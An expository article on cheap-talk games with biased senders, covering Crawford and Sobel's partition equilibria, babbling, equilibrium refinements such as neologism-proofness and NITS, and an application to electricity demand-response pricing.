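# Cheap talk with biased senders: when costless messages still carry information

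## What is cheap talk, and when could a listener believe it?

In game theory, cheap talk is costless, nonbinding communication that no one can verify. Examples include a broker calling a share a good buy and a job applicant describing her own talents. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, suspect that most information sharing happens this way, through ordinary informal conversation. Game theorists study when such talk tells a listener anything, given that speakers say whatever serves them best.

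Thomas Schelling noticed in 1960 that talk works differently between people who want the same outcome than between people who want opposite ones. According to *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory (Wolitzky, 2024), the cases in between prompted the field's founding model. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced that model and showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still reveal the truth roughly, but never exactly.

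Farrell and Rabin think a speaker can have a reason to tell the truth even when lying is free, and that doubts about this rest on a verbal confusion. Words do not enter anybody's payoff directly, but the listener's response to them does. A misinformed listener does something that is bad for her, and if that is also bad for the speaker, he has a reason not to misinform her.

### An adviser and an investor

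In a simple example, an adviser knows whether a project is weak or strong, and an investor does not. The project's quality is the *state*, the fact that one side knows and the other must infer. The adviser is the *sender* and the investor is the *receiver*. The project is equally likely to be weak or strong. The right investment is $2 million for a weak project and $8 million for a strong one.

Chance first determines the quality, which only the adviser sees. He then sends the investor any message he likes. The investor reads it and chooses an amount. Both receive payoffs that depend on the amount and the true quality, but not on the message.

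Suppose the investor loses the square of her error, measured in millions. Her best choice is then the average of the possible right amounts, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she gives probability *p* to a strong project, she invests 2 + 6*p*. If she knows only that the odds are even, she invests 5, misses by 3 whether the project is strong or weak, and loses 9.

Only the adviser's payoff will vary. His *bias* is the gap between the amount he wants invested and the amount the investor would want if she knew the state. An *aligned sender* has no bias in any state.

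### What an equilibrium requires

The standard prediction for games like this one is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. Magazinnik's *Lecture 7*, from another MIT course, defines it by four requirements. First, whoever has to move must hold some belief about what has happened so far. Second, each player's choice must be the best one given that belief and what the others will do. Third, beliefs must follow from the players' strategies by Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence) at every point that play reaches. Fourth, beliefs must also follow from Bayes' rule at points that play does not reach, wherever the rule can be applied.

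In the investment game this comes down to three checks:

1. In each state, no other message would get the adviser an investment he likes better.
2. After each message, the investor chooses the best amount for her given what she now believes.
3. Her belief after each message is the one that Bayes' rule yields from the adviser's actual habits of speech.

To apply the third check, suppose the adviser always calls a strong project "strong" and calls a weak one "strong" half the time. Out of every four projects, two are strong and two are weak, so the adviser calls three "strong", and two of those three are. An investor who hears "strong" should therefore put the probability that the project is strong at two thirds and invest 6. If the adviser never sends a particular message in the equilibrium, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the investor should believe after hearing it (an *off-path belief*),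 and the theory leaves that belief largely open.

In the first check, an adviser who considers lying takes the investor's reading of every message as given. Suppose that in the proposed equilibrium only advisers with strong projects say "strong", so the investor answers it with 8. An adviser with a weak project who says "strong" also gets 8, because the investor observes only the word and her response to it is already fixed. The proposed equilibrium therefore can't be defended by saying that she would see through him, or that the word would lose its value if he abused it. Any scepticism must already be part of how she reads the word when everybody behaves as expected.

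The same rule also works against honest advisers. If the investor plans to ignore everything her adviser says, he cannot win her over by starting to tell the truth, because her plan does not change.

### The same project with four advisers

Honesty can be an equilibrium only if the adviser would not prefer to lie to an investor who believes him. Such an investor invests 8 after "strong" and 2 after "weak". The table gives the payoffs for four kinds of adviser.

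| Adviser | Weak project, truth (2) | Weak project, lie (8) | Strong project, truth (8) | Strong project, lie (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0 | −36 | 0 | −36 |
| Opposed | 0 | +36 | 0 | +36 |
| Wants $2 million extra | −4 | −16 | −4 | −64 |
| Wants $4 million extra | −16 | −4 | −16 | −100 |

**Shared interests.** The aligned adviser loses exactly what the investor loses. He loses 36 if he lies and nothing if he tells the truth, so he tells the truth, and she is right to believe him. Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signaling* when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. In their example, a firm can give an applicant named Sally a demanding job or an undemanding one. Suppose she would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability is high, and overwhelmed in the demanding one if it is low. Then she tells the firm her true ability. Any words will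 do, even "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the firm understands the code.

**Opposed interests.** Suppose the adviser secretly works for a rival and gains whatever the investor loses. If the investor believed him, he would lie, because each lie would earn him 36. If the investor reversed his messages, treating "weak" as "strong", the adviser would gain by telling the truth.

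No other code would let his messages inform her. Suppose that his messages could lead to two or more different investments. With a weak project he wants her to invest as much as possible, so he always sends the message that brings the largest investment. With a strong project he wants her to invest as little as possible, so he never sends that message. It would then come only from weak projects, and an investor who worked this out would respond by investing 2. But 2 is the smallest amount she ever has reason to invest, so it can't be the largest of several different investments. Every message he sends must therefore lead to the same investment of 5.

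This argument requires the adviser's gains to equal the investor's losses exactly. Wolitzky warns that it may not hold when two players only rank the actions in opposite order. The sizes of the gains and losses also matter.

**Partly shared interests.** The third adviser wants the investor to do well but always wants a little more money in the project than she does, perhaps because he enjoys running bigger projects. His ideal amount is the investor's ideal plus a constant *b*, and his loss is the square of the distance from his own ideal. If *b* = 2, he would like her to invest 4 in a weak project. She invests 2 if he tells the truth, which is 2 too low for him, and 8 if he lies, which is 4 too high. He would like to exaggerate a little, but the only lie available raises the investment too much, so he tells the truth.

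With *b* = 4, the adviser wants 6 for a weak project. He lies because 8 is closer to 6 than 2 is. He starts lying once *b* exceeds 3, which is half the distance between the honest investments of 2 and 8. Above that point, messages can't be even partly informative. With a strong project, this adviser always prefers the larger of any two investments, so a message that led to the smaller one could come only from weak projects and would get 2. But an adviser with a weak project and a bias above 3 prefers any investment above 2, up to the maximum of 8, to getting 2, so nobody would send the low message.

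Below the cutoff there can be more than one informative equilibrium. One example is the earlier case where *b* = 2 and the adviser calls a weak project "strong" half the time. The investor answers "strong" with 6 and "weak" with 2. With a weak project the adviser wants 4, which is equally far from both, so he is willing to mix. With a strong project he prefers 6 to 2. This is therefore an equilibrium, and the investor still learns something. She loses 6 on average, compared with 0 under full honesty and 9 when she learns nothing. Mixing is worse than honesty for the adviser too. He loses 10 on average when he mixes, compared with 4 when he is honest and 13 when she learns nothing.

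Full honesty is possible at *b* = 2 partly because there are only two qualities. Wolitzky works through a case with four qualities (0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4) and a sender whose bias is 3/16. If the receiver believed every word, a sender at 0 could claim 1/4 and get within 1/16 of his ideal, while the truth would leave him 3/16 away. He gains from this small lie, so full honesty breaks down. The same happens with any fixed bias if the scale of qualities is fine enough.

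### Why babbling is always possible

Every one of these games has an equilibrium in which talk has no effect, whatever the adviser wants. In this equilibrium, the adviser chooses his words at random, without regard to the project. His words carry no information, so the investor is right to ignore them and invest 5. Since she ignores them, he has no reason to choose his words differently. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and they call an equilibrium *informative* if messages sometimes change what the receiver does.

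Ordinary words can convey as little as gibberish. The adviser could say "strong" every time, and the investor could treat that word, and any other she might hear, as uninformative.

Babbling is an equilibrium even between an investor and a perfectly aligned adviser. Both lose 9 when both could lose 0, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which is all an equilibrium requires. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when two people share a language and an interest in using it. But the definition of equilibrium allows it, so anyone who predicts that cheap talk will be informative needs a further reason to expect the informative equilibrium. We can still tell from the definition alone when babbling is the only equilibrium, as it is with the rival's adviser.

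### Two kinds of bias

The adviser who wants $2 million extra has a *constant bias*. He still wants more for a strong project ($10 million) than for a weak one ($4 million). If he exaggerates too much, a weak project could get more money than even he wants, which gives him a reason to limit his exaggeration.

By contrast, an adviser who earns a commission on every dollar invested wants as much money as possible in the project, whether it is weak or strong. Such a sender is a *partisan*, and his bias is *directional*. Farrell and Rabin get this case by changing one number in Sally's story. The demanding job now pays better, so she values it at 2 whatever her ability. She would claim high ability either way, so the firm learns nothing from her claim. For the same reason, the adviser on his own conveys nothing to the investor.

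The two kinds of sender behave alike when *b* is large. Once *b* passes 6, even the adviser with a weak project wants more than the $8 million that the investor would put in at her most optimistic, so he wants as much as he can get, just as a partisan would. When *b* is small, the two differ in kind, which is why a listener can get information from a slightly biased expert that she cannot get from a salesman.

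### Signalling, evidence and commitment

Economists study several other ways to get information from someone with an interest in the outcome, and each adds something cheap talk lacks.

In *costly signalling*, sending a message has a cost that depends on the truth. The classic case is Michael Spence's 1973 model of education, in which a degree sorts workers because it costs able workers less to earn. Dean (2017), in the Columbia lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, contrasts this with cheap talk, where sending a message costs nothing, whatever the sender's type.

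In *disclosure*, the receiver can check what the sender shows her, and he can withhold evidence but not forge it. Du (2023), in *Signaling Games*, treats signalling, disclosure and cheap talk as variants of a single game that differ only in how the message directly affects the sender's payoff. In signalling, the message reduces his payoff by an amount that depends on the truth. In disclosure, false claims carry a prohibitive penalty. In cheap talk, the message has no direct effect on his payoff.

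Under the third alternative, *commitment*, the sender chooses a reporting rule before he learns the state and keeps to it even when he would later rather not. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who must choose an investigation in advance and report whatever it finds. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, yet a well-designed investigation leads her to convict 60 percent of all defendants. Babbling cannot arise here, because the sender's public choice of rule determines what each message means.

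*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) compares cheap talk, disclosure and commitment in one small game. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The sender sees which ball is drawn, and the receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour. The sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's colour. Theory predicts that with cheap talk the receiver learns nothing and always guesses blue. With checkable evidence, the receiver should learn everything, because a sender with a red ball will show it, so one who shows nothing must have a blue ball. With full commitment, the sender should do best by reporting every red ball as red and half of the blue ones as red too. A report of "red" is then right half the time, which is just enough for the receiver to follow it, so the receiver guesses red two times in three.

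So in this game evidence serves the receiver better than commitment does, while the partisan would prefer commitment. But Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, identify conditions under which a partisan who has checkable evidence but cannot commit can reach the same outcome as he would with commitment.

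## How much can one sender with a small known bias reveal?

Crawford and Sobel studied an adviser who can neither show evidence nor commit in advance to how he will report. They showed that if his bias is small and the listener knows its size, he can credibly tell her which of a limited number of ranges the truth falls in. A smaller bias allows more ranges.

### The assumptions and the theorem

In their model the state can be any number from 0 to 1, such as the quality of a project, and the receiver's action is also a number. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) restate the assumptions in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*. In each state, each player has one ideal action and likes an action less the further it is from that ideal on either side. A higher state makes both players keener on higher actions and so raises both ideals. The sender's ideal is higher than the receiver's in every state. Both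 players know all this and how likely each state is, but only the sender knows the actual state.

The bias is one-sided, meaning the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose if she knew the truth. (A sender who always wants a lower action is the same case with the scale reversed.) Because preferences change smoothly along a scale with two ends, the gap between their ideal actions has a smallest value, which is above zero.

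Under these assumptions there is a largest number of different actions that the receiver can take in any equilibrium. Call it *N*\*. For every whole number *N* from 1 up to *N*\*, at least one equilibrium has exactly *N* actions. Every equilibrium has the same form:

- The states divide into *N* neighbouring intervals, and the sender reveals only which interval the state is in.
- The receiver takes the action that is best for her on average over that interval.
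- A sender whose state falls exactly on a boundary is indifferent between the actions for the two intervals that meet there.

Economists call this a *partition equilibrium*. With *N* = 1 it is babbling.

### Why exact honesty fails and intervals survive

Exact honesty fails here, as it does on a fine scale of separate qualities, because the sender can choose a lie of the right size. If he wants an action 0.1 higher than the receiver wants, and she believes any number she hears, he says 0.5 when the state is 0.4. The same problem arises if his messages are supposed to identify the state exactly on only part of the scale, however short.

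The states that lead to each action form an unbroken interval because of how the sender compares actions. For any two actions that the receiver sometimes chooses, if the sender prefers the higher one in some state, he also prefers it in every higher state, because higher states make him keener on higher actions. His preference between the two can therefore switch only once as the state rises, so the states that lead to the lower action all lie below those that lead to the higher one. For example, he would never use one message for very weak and very strong projects and a different one for those in the middle.

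Wolitzky looks at one switching point to prove that the number of intervals is limited. The sender is indifferent between the low and the high action at that point, so his ideal action lies between them. The receiver's ideal action in that state does too. She takes the low action only for states below the switching point, so it can't be higher than her ideal at that point, and by the same reasoning the high action can't be lower. The two actions are therefore at least as far apart as the two ideals, which always differ by at least the minimum gap. Only a limited number of actions fit on the scale at that spacing.

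The limit depends on the sender being biased in the same direction in every state. If the sender's and receiver's ideal actions coincided in even one state, there would be no minimum gap, and the argument would fail. The interval form is more robust. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici, 2015) shows that it holds for any probability distribution of a one-dimensional state when losses are quadratic and preferences differ.

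The theorem is correct, but its published proof contained a mistake. To show that every number of intervals up to the maximum is possible, Crawford and Sobel needed to show that if an equilibrium with *N* intervals exists, so does one with *N* − 1. Wolitzky locates the error in that step. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, gave a counter-example to the faulty statements and a correct proof.

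### Where the boundaries fall

To get numbers, economists usually use the *uniform-quadratic case*. Every state from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and each player's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and that player's ideal action. The receiver's ideal action equals the state, and the sender's equals the state plus a constant *b*. A receiver who knows only that the state lies in some interval therefore does best by choosing the interval's midpoint.

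Consider a boundary where a lower interval of length *L* meets an upper interval of length *U*. The lower action is *L*/2 below the boundary and the upper action is *U*/2 above it. A sender exactly on the boundary wants an action *b* above it. He is therefore *L*/2 + *b* away from the lower action and *U*/2 − *b* away from the upper one. He is indifferent only if these distances are equal, which gives

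*U* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length *ℓ*, then *N* intervals have a total length of *Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this total must equal 1. The lowest interval has a positive length only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

Two messages require a bias below 1/4, three require one below 1/12, and four require one below 1/24 (Jain and Roy, 2026, *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*). With *N* messages and bias *b*, the *i*-th boundary from the bottom lies at *i*/*N* + 2*bi*(*i* − *N*), a formula that *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) derives in a closely related model.

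With a bias of 0.1, two intervals are possible because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is less than 1. Three are not, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. The boundary between the two intervals is at 1/2 − 0.2 = 0.3. The sender says "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the receiver responds with an action of 0.15 or 0.65. If the state is exactly 0.3, the sender wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from either action. If the state is 0.2, he wants 0.3 and reports honestly, because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

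A bias of 0.05 allows three intervals, with boundaries at about 0.133 and 0.467. The receiver's actions are about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733.

When the sender's bias *b* is 0.25 or more, only babbling remains, and the receiver always chooses 0.5. At exactly 0.25, a sender who observes the lowest state, 0, wants the receiver to choose 0.25. That is equally far from 0.5 and from 0, the action the receiver would choose if the sender admitted the truth. With any larger bias, even this sender would rather have the receiver know nothing, so nobody would be willing to send a message meaning "low".

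The adviser who wanted $2 million extra in a project could be completely honest when the right investment was either $2 million or $8 million. If it can instead be any amount between those figures, all equally likely, his bias is a third of the range. That exceeds the limit of one quarter, so he conveys nothing.

The rule *U* = *L* + 4*b* also means that low messages are more precise than high ones. A sender who wants a higher action has less reason to understate, so his low claims can be narrow and still be credible. Senders with lower states would like to imitate high claims. A high claim deters them only if it covers so many states, and brings so high an action, that a sender just below the boundary finds that action excessive. With a bias of 0.01, the sender has seven messages. The lowest covers the bottom 2 percent of the scale and the highest covers the top 26 percent.

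The number of messages grows slowly as the bias shrinks. For a small bias *b*, it is roughly 1/√(2*b*), so the bias must fall to about a quarter of its size for the number to double. The sender has three messages at a bias of 0.05 and six at 0.0125.

### What the missing detail costs

When the receiver knows only that the state lies in an interval of length *ℓ*, her average squared error is *ℓ*²/12. To get her overall expected loss, weight this by the chance that the state falls in each interval, which is just the interval's length, and add up. With the lengths found above, the sum comes to

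1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if all *N* intervals had the same length. The second is the loss added because their lengths differ. Long intervals add more to her loss than short ones take away, because the squared error rises faster than the length.

At *b* = 0.1, the formula gives the receiver an expected loss of 1/48 + 0.01, or about 0.031. Under babbling, her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. A sender whose bias is a tenth of the scale can therefore remove more than three fifths of that loss by making one coarse distinction.

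| Bias | Most intervals possible | Shortest interval | Longest interval | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 |

For small biases, the receiver's loss in the finest equilibrium is close to *b*/3. The loss changes continuously even when the bias rises past a threshold and a message disappears, because that message's interval has shrunk to nothing by then.

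The last column exceeds the one before it by exactly *b*². With quadratic losses this holds in every equilibrium, whatever the distribution of the state. The receiver's action is the average state given what she has heard, so her errors average to zero across all the states, and the sender cannot push her actions up on average. His expected loss is therefore hers plus *b*².

Before either of them knows the state, the sender and receiver both want as much information to pass as possible. Adding a message shrinks the first term of the loss formula and enlarges the second. Jain and Roy calculate that going from *N* messages to *N* + 1 reduces the loss by (2*N* + 1)/3 times the amount by which the square of the threshold for *N* + 1 messages exceeds the square of the bias. This reduction is positive whenever the bias is below the threshold, which is exactly when the extra message is possible.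 Sender and receiver therefore both prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals.

The sender would do better still if the receiver could count on his honesty. At *b* = 0.1, his average loss would be 0.01 under full honesty, compared with about 0.041 in the best equilibrium. His temptation to exaggerate makes him worse off on average, even though he doesn't deceive the receiver in equilibrium.

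Before the sender learns the state, both players prefer the more informative equilibrium, but once he knows it they may disagree. Chen and colleagues point out that there is always a state in which babbling gives the sender exactly his favourite action. With *b* = 0.1, that state is 0.4. The sender then wants 0.5, which an uninformed receiver would choose, but the two-interval equilibrium gives him 0.65. At any state between 0.225 and 0.475, he would rather the receiver ignored him. The players' shared preference is therefore a reason to expect the more informative equilibrium only while neither knows the state, which makes it harder to say which equilibrium to expect.

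Calling the equilibrium with the most intervals the "most informative" can also mislead. Chen and colleagues note that an equilibrium with more actions does not usually just subdivide the intervals of one with fewer. At *b* = 0.05, the two-interval equilibrium has its boundary at 0.4, and the three-interval equilibrium has boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467. A receiver with quadratic losses is better off with three intervals, but someone who only needed to know whether the state was above 0.4 would learn it for certain from the two-interval equilibrium and sometimes be left in doubt by the three-interval one.

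### What condition (M) adds

Under the general theorem, an equilibrium exists for each number of intervals up to the maximum. Crawford and Sobel added a monotonicity condition, known as *condition (M)*, to also prove that there is only one equilibrium for each number and that both players prefer more intervals.

One way to build an equilibrium is to choose a first boundary and work up the scale. The sender at each boundary must be indifferent between the messages for the intervals on either side, so each boundary determines the next. The result is an equilibrium only if some boundary lands exactly on 1, the top of the scale. With *b* = 0.1 in the uniform-quadratic case, a first boundary at 0.3 puts the second at exactly 1, which gives the two-interval equilibrium. A first boundary at 0.2 fails because it puts the second at 0.8 and the third at 1.8.

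Condition (M) requires that raising the first boundary also raises every later one. For each possible number of intervals, only one first boundary then puts the last boundary at the top of the scale, so there is exactly one equilibrium of that size. Crawford and Sobel prove that under this condition both players' expected payoffs rise with the number of intervals. They also show that if the players settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the receiver does better when their preferences are more alike. The uniform-quadratic case satisfies (M) because the *i*th boundary is *i* times the first boundary plus 2*i*(*i* − 1)*b*.

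*Non-Uniqueness of Equilibria in One-Shot Games of Strategic Communication* shows that when the condition fails, two different partitions with the same number of intervals can both be equilibria, even for a fixed distribution of the state. The number of messages would then not be enough to give a single prediction. Szalay (2012), in *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders*, proves that for a class of payoff functions there is just one equilibrium of each size if the density of the state is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downward or is straight. Many familiar distributions qualify, including the uniform and the normal.

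### When the bias changes with the state

A constant bias makes calculation easier, but many senders want a higher action than the receiver in some states and a lower one in others. For example, an adviser who overreacts to everything he learns would want more invested in strong projects than the investor does, and less in weak ones. *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011) classifies such biases by the sender's preferences in the highest and lowest states. The bias is *outward* if the sender wants at least as high an action as the receiver in the highest state and at least as low an action in the lowest, as the overreacting adviser does. It is *inward* if the sender wants a strictly lower action than the receiver in the highest state and a strictly higher one in the lowest.

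Gordon proved in 2010 that, whatever the form of the bias, equilibria exist either for every number of intervals up to some maximum, as in Crawford and Sobel's theorem, or for every number of intervals without limit. There is a maximum if the bias always points up or always points down, but no maximum if the bias is outward.

If the sender wants less than the receiver at the bottom of the scale and more at the top, and both ideals change smoothly, the two ideals must coincide somewhere in between. Near that point the sender has almost no reason to lie, so there is no minimum gap between neighbouring actions.

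For example, suppose the uniform-quadratic case is changed so that the state is equally likely to lie anywhere from −1 to 1 and the sender's ideal is 1.125 times the state. He agrees with the receiver at 0, but wants 1.125 when she wants 1 and −1.125 when she wants −1. The earlier rule still applies, except that *b* is now the bias at each boundary. That bias is an eighth of the boundary's value, so above zero each interval is longer than the one below it by four times that, or half the boundary's value.

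Boundaries at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on satisfy this rule. At 1/2, for instance, the interval above has length 1/2 and the interval below has length 1/4. The receiver's actions for the two are 0.75 and 0.375, and their midpoint is 0.5625, which is the action the sender wants there. Adding mirror-image boundaries below zero gives an equilibrium with infinitely many messages. *Coarse Information Design* (2023) describes the same pattern for senders whose bias grows with the distance from zero, with narrow intervals near zero and wider ones further out.

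Even with infinitely many messages, the sender does not fully reveal the state. The top message in this example still covers everything from 1/2 to 1, a quarter of the scale. The receiver is left with about 3.6 percent of her initial uncertainty, measured by the variance of the state. An equilibrium with only four messages, divided at −0.4, 0 and 0.4, leaves 7 percent, so further messages add little. It matters more where on the scale the sender's and receiver's interests conflict. A constant bias of the same average size, relative to the length of the scale, also allows four messages but leaves about 12 percent of her uncertainty.

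### An application to electricity demand

*Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (Munif, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to electricity grids. In a demand-response programme, an aggregator helps balance supply and demand by adjusting how much power households and other consumers use. To do this well, it needs to know how urgently each consumer wants power. Consumers know this, but the aggregator cannot check what they report.

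The bias comes from the difference between what a consumer pays and what power costs to supply. A consumer pays a fixed tariff per unit and wants to use power until another unit is worth only the tariff. The aggregator in the model maximizes total benefit minus costs, and each additional unit of load costs more to serve than the last. Its ideal allocation therefore rises less steeply with a consumer's need than the consumer's own ideal does. The two ideals match at one level of need. Above that level the consumer wants more than the aggregator would allocate, and below it, less.

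The tariff determines where this point of agreement lies. If the point falls within the range of needs a consumer might have, the bias is outward and there is no limit on the number of messages. If the tariff is too high or too low, the point moves outside that range, the bias becomes one-sided, and only finitely many messages are possible. A regulated aggregator that announces the tariff in advance can therefore use it to get better information as well as to raise revenue. Munif and colleagues show that a single tariff minimises the average squared bias of every consumer who receives power. This tariff equals the expected marginal cost of supply under full information and places each consumer's point of agreement at their average need.

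With many consumers, each one's allocation of power normally depends on what the others report. The analysis assumes conditions under which the same consumers receive some power whatever anyone reports, so each consumer's choice of message can be treated as a separate game with one sender.

In simulations with 15 consumers and at most 20 messages each, the best tariff recovered 98.9 percent of the welfare that full communication would add over none. Raising that tariff by 1 percent cut the largest number of messages found from the limit of 20 to 9, 5 or 4, depending on the group of consumers. The number fell so sharply because supply costs in the simulation rise very slowly with load. The two ideals then increase with need at almost the same rate, so a slight change in the tariff moves the point where they meet a long way.

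The first few messages provide most of the possible gain, so losing later ones matters less. At the best tariff, two messages per consumer recovered 71.3 percent of that gain, and twelve recovered 98.6 percent.

Munif and colleagues also compared cheap talk with a naive rule, under which the aggregator believes every report and consumers misreport in response. In a smaller simulation with three consumers and more steeply rising costs, the naive rule did slightly better at the best tariff, recovering 97.4 percent of the gain against 93.8 percent for cheap talk. But when the tariff was wrong by up to 15 percent, the naive rule could do much worse than no communication, while cheap talk never did, because in equilibrium the aggregator allows for the consumers' incentives when it interprets their messages.

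These cheap-talk results assume that the aggregator and the consumers settle on an equilibrium in which messages carry information. In a check where each consumer's number of messages was drawn at random from 1 to 12, the median result was still 87.9 percent of the possible gain. But babbling is also an equilibrium at every tariff, and if every consumer babbles, the aggregator recovers none of the gain.

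## Why expect the informative equilibrium and not babbling?

Babbling is always an equilibrium too, so the interval results show only what a biased sender could convey. Chen and colleagues don't think the players' shared preference for equilibria with more intervals is enough reason to expect an informative one, because that preference can disappear once the sender knows the state. Economists have therefore looked for a *refinement*, an extra condition that separates plausible equilibria from implausible ones.

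### Why the usual refinements have no grip

In costly signalling, refinements restrict what the receiver may believe after a message that nobody sends in equilibrium. Suppose an equilibrium of Spence's education model survives only because employers would assume that anyone with an unexpected degree has low ability. The *intuitive criterion* of Cho and Kreps (1987) rules out that belief if only able workers could gain from getting the degree.

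Lai and Lim (2018) explain in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* that cheap talk need not have any unexpected messages. If an equilibrium has unused messages, the sender can pick one message he does use and, whenever he would have sent it, choose at random between it and all the unused ones. These messages then carry the same information, so the receiver responds to them all in the same way. Because they are also costless, the sender is willing to randomise. The outcome is unchanged, but every message is now used, so there are no off-path beliefs to restrict.

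*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes a criterion that picks the informative equilibrium in two simple cheap-talk games but can't single out the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model.

### Farrell's new words

In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), Joseph Farrell addresses the babbling problem by assuming that the players already share a language. Farrell and Rabin call this the *rich-language assumption*. Under it, a receiver who hears an unexpected sentence knows what it means and only has to decide whether to believe it.

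Farrell calls an unused message a *neologism*. He assumes that for any set of states there is an unused message meaning "the state is in this set". The message is credible if, when the receiver believes it, every sender whose state is in the set does strictly better than in the equilibrium and no other sender does. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if it has no credible neologism.

Babbling between the investor and her aligned adviser fails this test. Under babbling, she invests $5 million whatever he says. If she believed his claim that "the project is strong", she would invest $8 million. He wants that only if the project is strong, so the claim is credible.

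The test does not always favour more information. In Farrell and Rabin's right-to-silence game, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. A firm can hire her for either task or as a well-paid manager who chooses between them. She gets 3 as manager, 2 in the right task and 1 in the wrong one. The firm would make her manager if it knew nothing, but would assign her the right task if she revealed it. Full revelation is an equilibrium only if the firm interprets even "I won't tell you" as meaning one task or the other. Farrell and Rabin find that interpretation ludicrous and reject the general rule that people will share as much information as incentives allow.

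Lai and Lim tested Farrell's idea in the laboratory with two games of this kind. In both, the sender earned 20 by revealing the state and an average of 30 if the receiver learned nothing. In the first game, the sender preferred to withhold the state whichever it was, so a refusal to reveal it was credible. In the second, he preferred to withhold it in only one of the two states, so a refusal would have revealed the state. Across versions with two and three messages, subjects played the revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof, as in the second game.

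### Why no interval equilibrium passes

The test is too strict for the uniform-quadratic case. With a bias of 0.1, the receiver chooses 0.5 under babbling. If the sender says "the state is below 0.2" and the receiver believes him, she chooses 0.1 instead. A sender in state 0.2 wants 0.3, which is equally far from 0.1 and 0.5. Only senders in states below 0.2 gain from the claim, so it is credible and babbling fails the test.

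The two-interval equilibrium, with actions 0.15 and 0.65, fails at the other end of the scale. If the receiver believed the claim "the state is above 0.633", she would choose about 0.817. A sender at 0.633 wants 0.733, which is halfway between 0.65 and 0.817, so he is indifferent between those two actions. Senders in higher states would gain from making the claim, and senders in lower states would lose.

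Iwata's *Aggregative Approach to Cheap Talk Credibility* credits Farrell with showing that no equilibrium passes the test in this standard case. The receiver's highest action always averages over some lower states, so at any bias below 1/2, senders near 1 want to set themselves apart. When the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, babbling is the only equilibrium, and it fails too.

These high senders' claim probably should not count against the two-interval equilibrium. If they all switched to it, only senders with states between 0.3 and 0.633 would still send the old message "above 0.3", and the receiver should respond to that message with about 0.467. A sender at 0.6 would then also prefer the new message, so the new message would no longer be true. Farrell's definition does not account for this because it holds the receiver's response to the old messages fixed.

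### No incentive to separate

Chen and colleagues' condition, *no incentive to separate* (NITS), concerns only the sender with the lowest state. An equilibrium satisfies NITS if this sender likes its outcome at least as much as what he would get if the receiver knew his state.

With a bias of 0.1, the lowest sender wants the action 0.1. Babbling gives him 0.5, which is 0.4 too high. If the receiver could identify him, she would choose 0, which is only 0.1 too low. He would rather be identified, so babbling fails. The two-interval equilibrium gives him 0.15, which is only 0.05 too high, so he prefers it to being identified.

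The same comparison works for any bias *b* in the uniform-quadratic case. If the lowest sender is identified, the action is *b* away from his ideal. If the lowest interval has length *ℓ*, his equilibrium action is *ℓ*/2, which is worse for him than being identified only if *ℓ* exceeds 4*b*. With *N* intervals, this happens exactly when 2*N*(*N* + 1)*b* < 1, which is also the condition for *N* + 1 intervals to be possible. Every equilibrium therefore fails except the one with the most intervals.

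Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if an equilibrium fails NITS, there is another with one more action. Equilibria with the maximum number of actions must therefore pass, so NITS never rejects every equilibrium, whereas Farrell's test can. Under condition (M), only the equilibrium with the most actions passes, but without that condition several may pass, sometimes including babbling.

The two tests are related because whenever the lowest sender wants to separate, there is a credible neologism of the form "the state is below *t*", like the claim about 0.2 above. NITS rules out equilibria open to this objection but allows those open only to objections from the top of the scale.

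### Why should the lowest sender decide?

A sender with an upward bias always prefers revealing his true state to being taken for the lowest sender. Attributing unexpected messages to the lowest sender is therefore a mild assumption, but it rules out some equilibria. With a bias of 0.1, babbling is an equilibrium only if the receiver answers every possible message with exactly 0.5, because any other action would attract some sender. In the two-interval equilibrium, she can answer an unexpected message with 0 without tempting any sender to use it.

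Chen and colleagues also give several formal justifications. One adds evidence to the game by letting the sender prove that the state is no higher than it really is. Their example is a committee that wants the public to think it deliberated for longer than it did. When it announces its decision, it proves that it took no longer than that. Such evidence lets the lowest sender break any equilibrium that fails NITS, even though it seems useless for exaggerating, and it creates no new equilibria. This argument works without a shared language, but only with the right kind of evidence. If the sender could instead prove that the state is no lower than it is, the highest sender would do so, then the next highest, until everyone revealed the state.

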